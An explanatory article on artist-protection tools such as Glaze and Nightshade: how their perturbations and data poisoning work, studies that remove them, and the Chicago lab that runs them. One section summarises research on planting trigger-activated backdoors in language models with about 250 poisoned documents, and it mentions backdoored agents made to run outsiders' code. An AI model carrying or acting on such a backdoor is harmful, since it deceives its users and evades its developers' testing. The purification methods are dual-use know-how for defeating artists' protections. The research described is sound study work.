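A mimic can also give a picture to a generator and request a changed version, with no training. Glaze protects much less against this, and Qiu and colleagues' score for it fell to 49. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to redo paintings in a different style, with and without Glaze. In 54% to 57% of cases, depending on the measure, the result from the protected painting matched the request at least as well as the one from the original. That is close to the result expected if Glaze made no difference. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, so Glaze's age can't be the reason.

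Newer generators make this kind of copying easier. Models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image replace the network that guesses the noise with a diffusion transformer, which processes pieces of the prompt and the picture together. Many also learn by flow matching, in which the network learns the direction that leads from noise to a picture. Kang and colleagues write that protections transfer poorly between the two designs, and that only a handful of studies have tried to protect pictures from the newer one. Glaze works on the encoder, so a change of encoder probably affects it more than a change in the network that follows. In 2023 it worked against unfamiliar encoders, but those dated from the same period. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that an encoder retrained to be less sensitive to perturbations resisted Glaze.

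*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested protections on two of the newer editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. These editors can take a person or object from a single picture and put it into a new scene without fine-tuning, so there is no training for a cloak to corrupt. The study did not test Glaze, but it did test PhotoGuard and EditShield, two older tools that also work on the encoder. The researchers calculated the perturbations using each editor's own encoder, which gave the tools an advantage.

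On FLUX.2, human judges considered 67% of ordinary edits successful without protection, 9% with PhotoGuard and 14% with EditShield. So changing what the encoder produces can still work on a generator of the new design. But PhotoGuard's perturbations had an LPIPS score of 0.39 and EditShield's had 0.25, five to eight times the limit that Glaze used in 2023, although studies may calculate LPIPS somewhat differently. On FIBO-Edit, the perturbations were even more visible, yet 41% of edits still succeeded with PhotoGuard and 23% with EditShield.

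Grebe and colleagues' method, VETO, disrupts how the editing model looks up details in the original picture. It cut successful edits on FLUX.2 to under 2%, with an LPIPS score of 0.12. But the picture's owner needs the model's weights to calculate the perturbation, and companies do not publish the weights of many of the most widely used image generators.

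## How does Nightshade corrupt what an image generator learns?

If enough pictures altered with Nightshade get into a generator's training data, the model learns a false meaning for a word. For example, it draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. Nightshade works against the companies that train the generators, whereas Glaze, an earlier tool from the same Chicago lab, protects an artist from someone who fine-tunes a generator on that artist's pictures.

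Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that an attacker who wants to corrupt one word only has to compete with the pictures from which the model learns that word. Otherwise the attack would seem unlikely to work, because Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and earlier poisoning attacks typically had to supply close to 20% of the training data. For a collection of 600 million pictures, that would be about 120 million.

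### How many pictures teach one word

They measured this in LAION-Aesthetics, a public collection of about 600 million captioned pictures. They treated each noun in the captions as a concept and counted the pictures whose captions included it. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000 pictures. Ten words that people often use in prompts for the image generator Midjourney averaged 0.07%, or about 420,000 pictures.

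A model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy". Even when Shan and colleagues counted pictures captioned with words of similar meaning, more than 92% of the concepts each accounted for less than 0.2% of the pictures.

The Nightshade researchers first tried a crude attack that pairs captions about one concept, such as dogs, with pictures of another, such as cats. They trained a model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and attacked 121 concepts, made up of 91 objects and 30 art styles. Each concept had about 2,260 clean pictures. With 500 mislabelled pictures, the attack succeeded 82% of the time as judged by people and 77% as measured by CLIP. With 1,000, the rates were 98% and 92%.

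The 500 mislabelled pictures amount to 22% of the clean pictures for that concept. The earlier figure of about 20% was therefore still roughly right, but for one concept rather than the whole collection. Rarer concepts were easier to corrupt.

### Poison that looks correctly labelled

A person checking the data can easily spot a cat captioned as a dog. With Nightshade, the picture and its caption still appear to match to people, but the model learns something different from them.

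The attacker chooses a concept, such as "dog", and an unrelated or wrong one for the model to draw instead, such as "cat". The attacker then selects pictures whose captions are clearly about dogs, because a caption that mentions a dog in passing teaches the model little about the word. For each picture $x$, Nightshade takes a picture $x_A$ of the wrong concept and looks for a perturbation $d$ that solves

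$$\min_d\;\big\|\Phi(x+d)-\Phi(x_A)\big\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(d)-p,\,0\big)$$

This is the formula for Glaze with a picture of a cat in place of the redrawn artwork. As before, $\Phi$ is the encoder and the second term penalises changes that people would notice. The result still looks like a dog to a person, but the encoder gives it features close to those of a cat. A model trained on it learns to connect the word "dog" in the caption with those features.

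The pictures of the wrong concept come from an image generator. Photographs of cats vary in pose, background and lighting, but generated ones can be plain and typical, so the poisoned pictures all teach the model nearly the same thing. Suppose 10,000 clean pictures each push the model one step in a random direction. Most of these pushes cancel, so together they typically move it about 100 steps. If 200 poisoned pictures all push in one direction, they move it 200 steps. Clean pictures of dogs all show dogs, so their pushes cancel less than random ones would, but consistency still gives the poisoned pictures influence out of proportion to their number.

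### How many poisoned pictures it took

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the model they had trained from scratch and on three already trained models: Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd. They trained those three further on 100,000 clean pictures plus the poisoned ones, as a company might do to update a product.

The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84% with 200. About 100 were enough to make SDXL draw the wrong concept. Even when the generated images still showed the right concept, they often had defects, such as a dog with six legs. People considered only 40% of these images usable after 25 poisoned pictures and 20% after 50.

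The perturbations also transferred between models. When Shan and colleagues calculated them on one model and trained another on the poisoned pictures, an attack with 200 pictures still succeeded more than 72% of the time. However, all four models were open, and the attacker had a similar kind of encoder.

The 100 poisoned pictures for SDXL were added in further training, after the models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures. A word that appears with 0.07% of pictures would turn up in only about 70 of the 100,000 clean ones used in that further training, so 100 poisoned pictures would outnumber them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about small updates to a model but weaker evidence about training a large one from the beginning.

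In another test, they added clean pictures to the data for the model trained from scratch and measured how many poisoned ones the attack needed for a 90% success rate. The number rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging about 2% of them. If the same proportion held for a collection of 600 million, a word with 420,000 pictures would require about 8,400 poisoned ones, or more if pictures for related words were also counted. Ben Zhao gives a similar estimate in MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, saying that damaging the larger commercial models would take thousands of poisoned samples.

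Thousands of pictures for one word is far fewer than 120 million, but more than most artists could supply alone. Artists combining their pictures would have to target the same word. The attack would work best if they also chose the same wrong concept, because poisoned pictures that push the model toward different concepts partly cancel each other out.

### Spread to other words

If Nightshade affected only the exact word "dog", a user could avoid it by typing "puppy". Shan and colleagues therefore tested whether it also affected other words. They measured each word's distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's feature space and counted words less than 4.8 units away as related. They based this threshold on the distances between synonyms.

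| Distance from the poisoned word | Success with 100 poisoned pictures | Success with 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 5% | 6% |

Besides synonyms, the poisoning also affected phrases that are far from the poisoned one in feature space but are often associated with it. After the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", the model drew the wrong style when asked for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt didn't mention fantasy. A request for Van Gogh's style still worked.

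Attacks on different words can also combine. The researchers poisoned "dog" towards "cat" and "fantasy art" towards impressionism in the same model, then asked for a dog in the style of fantasy art. The model drew a cat in a style that resembled impressionism.

### When a whole model fails

Poisoning enough concepts at once makes a model draw badly even when the prompt contains none of them. Shan and colleagues poisoned SDXL with 100 pictures for each concept, then scored its output on how well the pictures matched their prompts and on FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones.

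| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned share of the training pictures | Match with the prompt (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise instead of pictures | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

These shares are based on the 100,000 clean pictures reported in the paper's main text. An appendix reports 50,000, which would make the shares higher. Either way, breaking the whole model took poison on the scale that older attacks needed. In a collection of 600 million pictures, 25,000 poisoned ones would be about 0.004%, so this experiment gives little reason to expect that artists could make a large commercial model collapse.

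The paper reported the collapse but had no theory of it. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the same lab, supplied one. It represents the model's text features and picture features as two networks of points, with similar items joined. The model then learns to draw by matching the points of one network to those of the other. This is easiest when neighbouring points in one network match neighbouring points in the other, as "dog" and "wolf" do with pictures of two similar animals.

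Poisoning breaks that pattern. If the training data pairs "dog" with hats, "wolf" with bicycles and "fox" with chandeliers, the model has to match words with similar meanings to very different pictures. Ding and colleagues proved that a measure of this difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjectured that past some level of difficulty, no practical model can learn the matching, and that models will instead learn something like an average, which corresponds to no meaningful picture.

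Their experiments supported the conjecture. They poisoned up to 500 common nouns with 40 pictures each and mapped which parts of a generated picture the model connected with each word. With one noun poisoned, the model connected "bird" with a chandelier. As the number of poisoned nouns grew, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon", which were unrelated to any of those nouns, turned into scattered noise. This happened in models trained from scratch and in existing models trained further. At 500 nouns, however, 40% of the training pictures (20,000 of 50,000) were poisoned.

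Attackers could cause the collapse by poisoning fewer concepts if they used plainly mislabelled pictures rather than pictures with hidden perturbations. Ding and colleagues found no standard defence that stopped the collapse or repaired the model efficiently. The practical remedy was to go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. A company that keeps such copies could lose the time and money it spent on one round of training, but it would still have a working product.

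Collapse is a problem for an attacker who wants to plant many hidden associations unnoticed. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) uses the same modelling approach to study how such an attacker could avoid collapse.

### Defences in the original tests

A company could also try to remove the poison before training. Shan and colleagues tested several ways to do this:

- **Checking whether pictures match their captions.** Software that scores the match caught 89% of the crudely mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's. Of the pictures it flagged in the Nightshade test, 63% were poisoned. Removing them lowered the attack's success rate by only about 4 percentage points.
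- **Discarding pictures with unusually high loss.** This removed less than half of the poison and many harmless pictures, because ordinary pictures from the web are also varied and badly captioned.
- **Writing new captions.** A captioning model usually described the poisoned picture of a dog as a dog, just as a person would, and so restored the harmful pairing.

The matching software failed because the perturbation barely affected the features it extracts, which serve a different purpose from those the generator's encoder extracts. A person would miss the perturbation for the same reason. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a company might catch more poisoned images by building a checker more like its own generator.

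These tests used general-purpose filters. *LightShed*, a later attack that learns from examples of the protection tools' own output, identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures.

### Outside the laboratory

The lab released Nightshade on 18 January 2024. Lead author Shawn Shan had told Keegan (2023) of The Markup, a technology news site, that the tool could affect only pictures scraped in future. A company can keep using a clean collection it already has. Nightshade also does not hide an artist's style, and the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* recommends that artists worried about imitation not post pictures treated only with Nightshade.

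Nobody has shown that Nightshade damaged a deployed commercial model. The 2023 experiments did not include one, and no well-documented case seems to have appeared since. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that Nightshade has never had an effect, because a company that noticed distorted images could restore an older model without saying so. Partial damage would also be hard to distinguish from an image generator's ordinary errors.

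Other researchers have reproduced the attack on open models. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for Nightshade of 44% to 91% on SDXL and 52% to 94% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model from October 2024. The basic method therefore works on a newer generator design than those in the original tests.

Duan and colleagues also found a reason the poison may work less well on finished products. Many companies now add a last stage of training in which the model learns from people's preferences between pictures. Of the 14 generators they surveyed, none released before May 2025 had reported using preference training, while every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had. To test its effect, they poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew a particular politician when asked for a joker, then gave it clean preference training on varied prompts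 about jokers. The poison's effect gradually faded. However, this test favoured the defender, because a company would not normally know which word to retrain.

### A fixed number of documents

In October 2025, a study of language models seemed to contradict the idea that the amount of poisoned data must grow with the amount of clean data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in every size of model they tried.

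The researchers trained each model from scratch, at sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. They gave larger models more text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Models with the backdoor produced gibberish after the trigger phrase but wrote normally without it. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50, and 250 poisoned documents raised it by more than 200 in models of every size. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. The team trained 72 models, including three copies of each combination of size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents, so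 the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Nightshade needs more poison as the clean data grows, but the backdoor does not, likely because much less of the clean data contradicts the backdoor. Nightshade has to change the meaning of a word that the model also learns from many correct examples, so doubling the number of clean pictures of dogs doubles the evidence against the poison. A rare trigger phrase has no ordinary meaning to overcome, so doubling the clean text adds almost nothing that contradicts it. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation against Nightshade, and the two studies also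 differ in the type of model and data.

An earlier result on images is consistent with this. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), poisoning 1,000 of 400 million images was enough to make a model that matches images with text mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. That attack only had to change the model's answer for one picture, about which the clean data contained little, rather than the meaning of a common word.

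The figure of 250 therefore can't be applied to Nightshade. The attacks also differ in how easily the people who run a model can detect them. Anyone who asks a generator poisoned by Nightshade for a dog may notice the problem, including the company's own testers. A backdoor passes ordinary tests because testers are unlikely to type the trigger.

The language-model result concerns gibberish, which is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex aims, such as making a model write insecure code. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not writing 250 of them.

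Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they planted a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, its success rate slowly fell as they continued training on clean text. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain why. They suggested further work on agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as writing text. Hu, Hu and Loughridge (2026) have since studied backdoors in agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with attacks that include making an agent run an outsider's code.

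## How easily can these protections be removed from an image?

Purification means processing a protected picture to remove its perturbation. Researchers have published new ways to do this every year since 2023, and the Chicago lab has responded to several of them. As with cloaked faces, the mimic acts after the protection is applied and can try one method after another.

### Pictures that change when a model rebuilds them

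*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described the first purification method aimed at tools like Glaze. (Its lead author is Bochuan Cao of Pennsylvania State University, not the Michigan researcher Yulong Cao.) The method relies on a side effect of Glaze's cloak. When an image generator's encoder compresses an ordinary picture and its decoder rebuilds it, the picture comes back almost unchanged. A picture with Glaze comes back looking different, because Glaze has moved its encoding towards another style and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that encoding.

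IMPRESS therefore searches for a picture $x$ that survives this round trip and still looks like the protected picture $x'$:

$$\min_x\;\big\|x-\Psi(\Phi(x))\big\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')-p,\,0\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the encoder and $\Psi$ is the decoder. Suppose a pixel in the original picture has a brightness of 0.50, which becomes 0.51 after encoding and decoding, a squared error of 0.0001. In the protected picture, the same pixel starts at 0.52 and becomes 0.60, a squared error of 0.0064. The search adjusts the pixels to reduce such errors. The second term stops it from producing an unrelated picture that also has a low error, such as a plain grey square.

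The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 pictures by each of several historical artists, then used CLIP to check whether the artist's genre was among the three most likely for each imitation. The genre was in the top three for 90.8% of imitations based on clean pictures, 42.5% of those based on pictures protected with Glaze, and 87.0% of those based on protected pictures that had been purified. Compressing or resizing the protected pictures helped the mimic much less than purification did.

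The team had rebuilt Glaze from the published description, and that version seems to have been weak. In the Chicago lab's own tests, the artist's genre ranked in the top three for only about 4% of imitations of Glaze-protected art.

Cao and colleagues also tried to strengthen Glaze by adding the round-trip error to its formula. At the best setting, purification still raised the mimic's score from 40.8% to 81.9%. When they gave the new term much more weight, the cloak nearly stopped working, and the mimic scored 77.1% before purification. The two aims probably conflict, because Glaze works by making the encoding describe a different style, and the round-trip error is low only when the encoding describes the original.

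The Chicago lab ran the IMPRESS code and published its objections that December. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that the generator had already learned the styles of painters like Monet and Van Gogh, so success with them was weak evidence that IMPRESS would work on the living artists Glaze is meant to protect. When they tried it on two such artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations had obvious defects. IMPRESS also did badly on two historical painters whose work has smooth surfaces, and it blurred pictures that had never been cloaked.

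They also objected to the scoring. CLIP may classify a very bad cubist painting as cubism, so a high score doesn't mean the imitation is any good. This is a fair criticism, but it also applies to the automatic scores in the lab's original Glaze paper. The response relies on sample pictures from four artists, with no ratings, so it shows that IMPRESS can fail on the artists who matter most but not how often it does.

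### Noisy upscaling

Hönig, Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind ran a stronger test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They tried four removal methods on Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The most effective method, noisy upscaling, uses a model that enlarges a picture and fills in the missing detail.

An upscaler alone doesn't remove a cloak, but this one can if a mimic first adds noise to the protected picture. Its developers trained it on pictures with random noise, so it learned to replace noise with plausible detail. The added noise hides much of the fine perturbation, and the upscaler then removes both. Earlier tests combined the upscaler with image compression instead, which worked badly because the upscaler magnified the compression marks.

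The researchers chose five historical and five working artists, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each, and generated images for 10 prompts. Raters then compared two imitations of the same artist. One came from a model trained on protected pictures, usually after purification, and the other from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five raters judged each pair for quality and for style. For either question, the success rate for one artist is

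$$\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{raters}}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{rater prefers the imitation from protected art}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If raters prefer the imitation from protected art in 21 of the 50 comparisons, the rate is 42%. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference to the mimic, and a rate near zero means it worked almost perfectly.

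Even when nobody tried to remove the protection, imitations made from pictures protected with Glaze 1.1.1 scored 30%, while Hönig and colleagues calculated that the lab's 2023 results implied at most 10%. They attributed the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning program. Theirs was widely available and had not been designed to defeat Glaze. With noisy upscaling, the median artist's rate against Glaze rose to 40%. The method worked about as well on working artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answers the lab's main objection to IMPRESS.

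When the researchers picked the best of the four methods for each prompt, the results for most artists were at least as good as imitations made from unprotected art. That comparison gave the mimic four tries and the unprotected baseline only one. This realistically shows what a patient mimic can do, but it overstates how completely any one method removes the cloak.

The raters were paid online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Shan and colleagues had already argued that such raters often can't tell whether an imitation has succeeded. Hönig and colleagues replied that laypeople buy art, so an imitation that satisfies them can take customers away from an artist. The measure is also relative, because a score of 50% means that the imitation is as good as one made from the originals, and for some artists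 those imitations were poor.

Protection varied a great deal between artists, and none of the tools lets artists check how vulnerable their own work is.

### What the Chicago lab accepted

The Glaze team confirmed the attack's effect in a public note and explained why it works better on some pictures. The noise destroys much of the original, and the upscaler estimates the missing detail. Removing more of the cloak this way also removes more of the artist's brushwork. Flat colours are easy to estimate, so they survive well, but faces, heavy texture and strong contrast are damaged. IMPRESS had struggled with smooth surfaces, so a mimic with both methods could choose the better one for each picture.

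The lab's first tests used its own version of the attack. After the researchers shared their code, the lab acknowledged that their version produced better images.

The two teams disagreed more about version 2.0, on which the lab had found some effect. Hönig and colleagues tested it at its highest setting on the art of Stas Voloshin, a working artist who draws in a cartoon style. They found that the marks were more visible than before and that noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation. They tested only one artist, and the lab agrees that removal works best on this kind of style. But the lab had announced better protection for cartoons as one of the main improvements in version 2.0.

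They also disagreed about whether to release such tools at all. Hönig and colleagues warned that an insecure tool may persuade artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The lab answered that spam filters and virus scanners are useful even though people keep getting around them, and that artists will update their tools and protect their pictures again. The comparison is imperfect because updating a spam filter helps with future mail, but updating Glaze or Fawkes does nothing for pictures that have already been copied.

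### Why a public tool helps people undo it

As with Fawkes, anyone can run Glaze or Nightshade on pictures they choose. With enough pairs of originals and protected copies, they can train a network to turn protected pictures back into clean ones without knowing how the tools work. The lab can't easily prevent this because the tools have to be public for artists to use them.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *BridgePure* that a mimic may need only a few pairs of unprotected and protected images to remove Glaze's protection. They ran 5 or 10 unprotected paintings by Voloshin through Glaze 2.1 and trained a model on the resulting pairs. The model learned to start from a protected picture and move step by step to the original, so it kept brushstrokes that other methods blur. They then used it to clean 20 other paintings by Voloshin. Generators fine-tuned on the cleaned paintings no longer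 produced the irregular patterns that Glaze had caused.

The evidence about Glaze again consists of sample images from one artist. The tests are larger for other protections, which try to make photographs useless for training classifiers. One of these had cut a classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 13.5%, and purification with 500 pairs brought it back to 93.9%. Wang and colleagues suggested that protection services should check whether users own the pictures they submit, but that would be difficult for a program that artists run on their own computers.

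*LightShed*, from Cambridge, Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio, appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025. It also learns from the tools' output, but its network reconstructs the perturbation instead of the clean picture. According to Martin and colleagues, the program then measures how much irregular detail the reconstruction contains. For an unprotected picture, the reconstruction should be almost blank. If it contains enough detail, the program flags the picture and subtracts the reconstructed perturbation from it.

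The program identified 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. In a collection of 600 million pictures, roughly 8,400 Nightshade pictures might be needed to change what a model learns for a common word. At that detection rate, only about two of them would get through, so a company screening the collection would have little to worry about. The program might still flag some clean pictures in a collection that large. Most tests would not detect a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, but it would affect 6,000 pictures in the collection.

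Those figures measure detection. A company that detects Nightshade could discard the picture, in which case the poison would fail, but an artist who only wanted to stay out of the training data would succeed. Removal is worse for the artist because it makes the picture usable for training again. According to the LightShed team's website, their method removes both Nightshade and Glaze, and they share the code only with other researchers on request.

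Lead author Hanna Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know "that they are still at risk". Shan replied that the tools are a deterrent. The Glaze Project's list of known attacks on Glaze includes only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling.

### The pattern in the perturbations

In December 2025, Martin and colleagues studied why networks can detect these perturbations so reliably. They found that the patterns added by Glaze and Nightshade follow the content of each picture but are also regular and have low entropy, so one part of a pattern helps to predict the rest. Applying the two tools one after the other makes a protected picture easier to detect.

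It may be difficult to design a perturbation without such a pattern. Random noise of the same strength has no pattern to learn, but it barely affects a model, as the earliest experiments with handwritten digits showed. A calculated perturbation works because it depends consistently on the picture and the encoder, and another network can learn that relationship. Less regular perturbations might be harder to remove, but they would still have to mislead the generator.

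### Removal with general-purpose image editors

By 2026, a mimic no longer needed a specialised method or any training pairs. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a short written instruction to clean them up. These models have learned from huge collections what clean pictures look like, and most compress a picture before redrawing it, which discards some fine detail.

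They ran eight case studies on six protections, three of which are watermarks for identifying an image's origin. The table gives one result for each protection.

| Protection | What the researchers measured | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Faces that a manipulation model could reconstruct as the right person | 0% | 77.8% |
| SIREN, for tracing pictures used in fine-tuning | Generated images traced to protected pictures | 100% | 1.6% |
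| Mist, against style mimicry | Imitations with the right style among CLIP's top three | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| PRC watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% |
| VINE watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

Cleaning weakened all six protections but left two of the watermarks mostly detectable. The VINE watermark is hidden in broad, gradual changes to the picture, which image editors tend to preserve. But much of the mark was near the edges, and cropping away less than 1% of the picture cut detection to 6.6%.

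Pleimling and colleagues did not test Glaze or Nightshade. Of the tools they tested, Mist is the closest to Glaze because it also targets the encoder, but its result in the table comes from 19 Van Gogh paintings and a CLIP score. The Chicago lab's objections to IMPRESS apply to both the paintings and the score. In a separate study using pictures of cats, people usually thought that images generated from Mist-protected pictures cleaned by GPT-4o matched the description better than images generated from pictures that had never been protected. GPT-4o evidently improved the pictures as well as cleaning them. That helps someone who wants convincing images of cats, but it could hurt someone trying to mimic an artist if the model replaces the artist's peculiarities with its own more polished style.

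The same study found that LightShed did poorly against Mist, so a purifier that does very well on one tool can do badly on another. Raters preferred the images from unprotected pictures in more than 85% of comparisons, even though the LightShed team had supplied a version trained for Mist.

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design protections that would survive their attack, by running the cleaning model while they calculated the perturbation. UnGANable's protection survived on only about 3 of 17 faces, and SIREN's still disappeared completely. Both attempts added this step to existing protections, so a tool built differently from the start might do better.

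### Protection against whom?

Hönig and colleagues judge a protection by whether it withstands an adaptive attack, the usual standard for defences in security research. Glaze 1 and 2.0 fail that test. Glaze 2.1 probably fails it too, given the BridgePure results, although a study with ratings and more artists would provide stronger evidence.

The Chicago lab's argument depends on how much the tools hinder people who make less effort, so the most relevant number is the 30% for Glaze without any removal. The figure would be about 50% if Glaze had no effect. Glaze therefore made careless imitations worse in quality, but by much less than the lab's original results suggested.

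Purification adds little work for someone with 20 pictures by one artist, but it could add a noticeable expense for a company. If cleaning a picture takes one second on a graphics card, cleaning 600 million would take 1,000 cards about a week. A company could save most of that by running a fast detector first and cleaning only the pictures it flags. Removing the protections may also carry a legal risk, at least in the United States, where copyright law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a work. Shan and colleagues raised the possibility that this covers removing Glaze, but called it an open question.

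None of these studies measured what mimics do when they come across a protected picture, but an experiment could. Researchers would commission new work from artists whose styles no generator has learned. They would randomly assign each picture to be published with Glaze, with equally visible random noise, or unaltered. They would then pay people with different levels of skill to imitate each artist within a fixed time, using any tools they liked, without telling them about the protection. Artists and buyers would rate the imitations without knowing which pictures each was based on. Comparing the three groups would separate the effect of Glaze's calculation from the effect of the pictures looking worse.

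Glaze would be useful, even though experts can defeat it, if many participants gave up or produced poor copies, but it would fail by the lab's standard as well if most of them cleaned the pictures within minutes.

The experiment would also have to test whether protection changes how much artists publish. Researchers could give the tool to a random half of a group of artists and count the pictures each half posted over a year. If Glaze prevented 30% of successful imitations per picture but artists posted 50% more pictures because they trusted it, the total number of successful imitations would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). The artists might still gain from showing more of their work.

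## What does it take for a university lab to run a protection tool for artists?

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that people use for their work, so the SAND Lab has had to answer requests, fix bugs and respond to attacks since releasing them. Two professors lead the lab, which has at most a dozen doctoral students and a few younger students.

### An email about Fawkes

Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator who had left a scientific career, found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photos of herself on her website. In 2022 she wrote to ask the lab if Fawkes could also protect her art. It couldn't, but she invited the researchers to an online meeting that artists were planning. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) reports that she expected them to stay if someone gave them an interesting problem. Zhao later recalled being "utterly confused" about why art would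 need protection, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*.

The Concept Art Association, an American artists' group, held the meeting that November. Greg Rutkowski, whose name had become a popular prompt, said he had searched for it online and found generated pictures signed with it. Zhao offered the lab's help and suggested several ideas, including a way to track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could share the profits. The host, the concept artist Karla Ortiz, preferred a tool that would make a model produce bananas whenever someone typed her name into a prompt. The lab released Glaze four months later, and it is much closer to Ortiz's idea than to profit sharing.

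### What the artists contributed

Ortiz gave the lab her entire catalogue for testing. Shan and colleagues thank her, Van Deun and six other artists by name in the Glaze paper, and their conference slides name eight more. After the release, artists helped design the program's interface, made instruction videos and ran advertising campaigns on Instagram.

Artists' organisations also distributed the lab's first survey, which 1,207 people answered, 96% of them artists. Nearly all the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had already started posting less or taking work down, or expected to. Of that group, 55% thought this would significantly harm their careers, or about 29% of all the artists who posted online. Glaze was meant to spare artists the choice between being copied and harming their careers by posting less. Many respondents objected less to image generators themselves than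 to companies using their pictures without permission or payment.

The survey is good evidence of what the likely users of Glaze wanted, but it does not represent artists in general, because it reached people through professional networks whose members were already worried about AI. The Concept Art Association, which helped distribute the survey, had raised more than $200,000 to oppose AI art.

Shan and colleagues also made artists the main judges of whether Glaze worked, since there is no formula for whether a picture successfully imitates Ortiz's work. Ortiz is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against several image-generator companies. Artists in that position know best what a protection tool has to do, but they are not neutral about whether it succeeds.

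The web version of Glaze originally used an automatic CLIP score to check whether each cloak was strong enough. In autumn 2023 the lab realised that the score measured whether the false style had appeared in the imitations but not how much of the artist's own style was left, so some pictures had passed with weaker protection than intended. After many full tests and visual checks, the lab dropped the score and set the strength according to the type of art.

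### WebGlaze and its waiting list

The lab had designed Glaze for artists with desktop computers, but soon learned that many worked on phones and tablets, or on older computers without a suitable graphics card. In August 2023 it opened WebGlaze, a free website where an artist uploads a picture, chooses how strongly to protect it and receives the protected copy by email. The lab says it deletes both copies immediately. WebGlaze first ran on Amazon's cloud, partly paid for with free credits that expired after a year, and now runs on a university server in the basement of the lab's building.

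Artists need an invitation, which the lab gives to any human artist who does not use generative AI. In summer 2024, demand grew faster than the team could handle. Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* reports hundreds of requests a day and waits of weeks or months. If checking one request took two minutes, 300 requests would take ten hours. The people checking requests were mostly volunteers, and Zhao said they probably could not keep up even if they did nothing else.

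Artists sent their requests as direct messages on Instagram and Twitter, and the team answered the oldest first. An artist who wrote again to ask about the delay went to the back of the queue, because the new message moved the conversation to the top of the inbox. Zhao has also handed out invitations in person, and announced that he would bring about 500 to the LightBox Expo art convention in October 2025.

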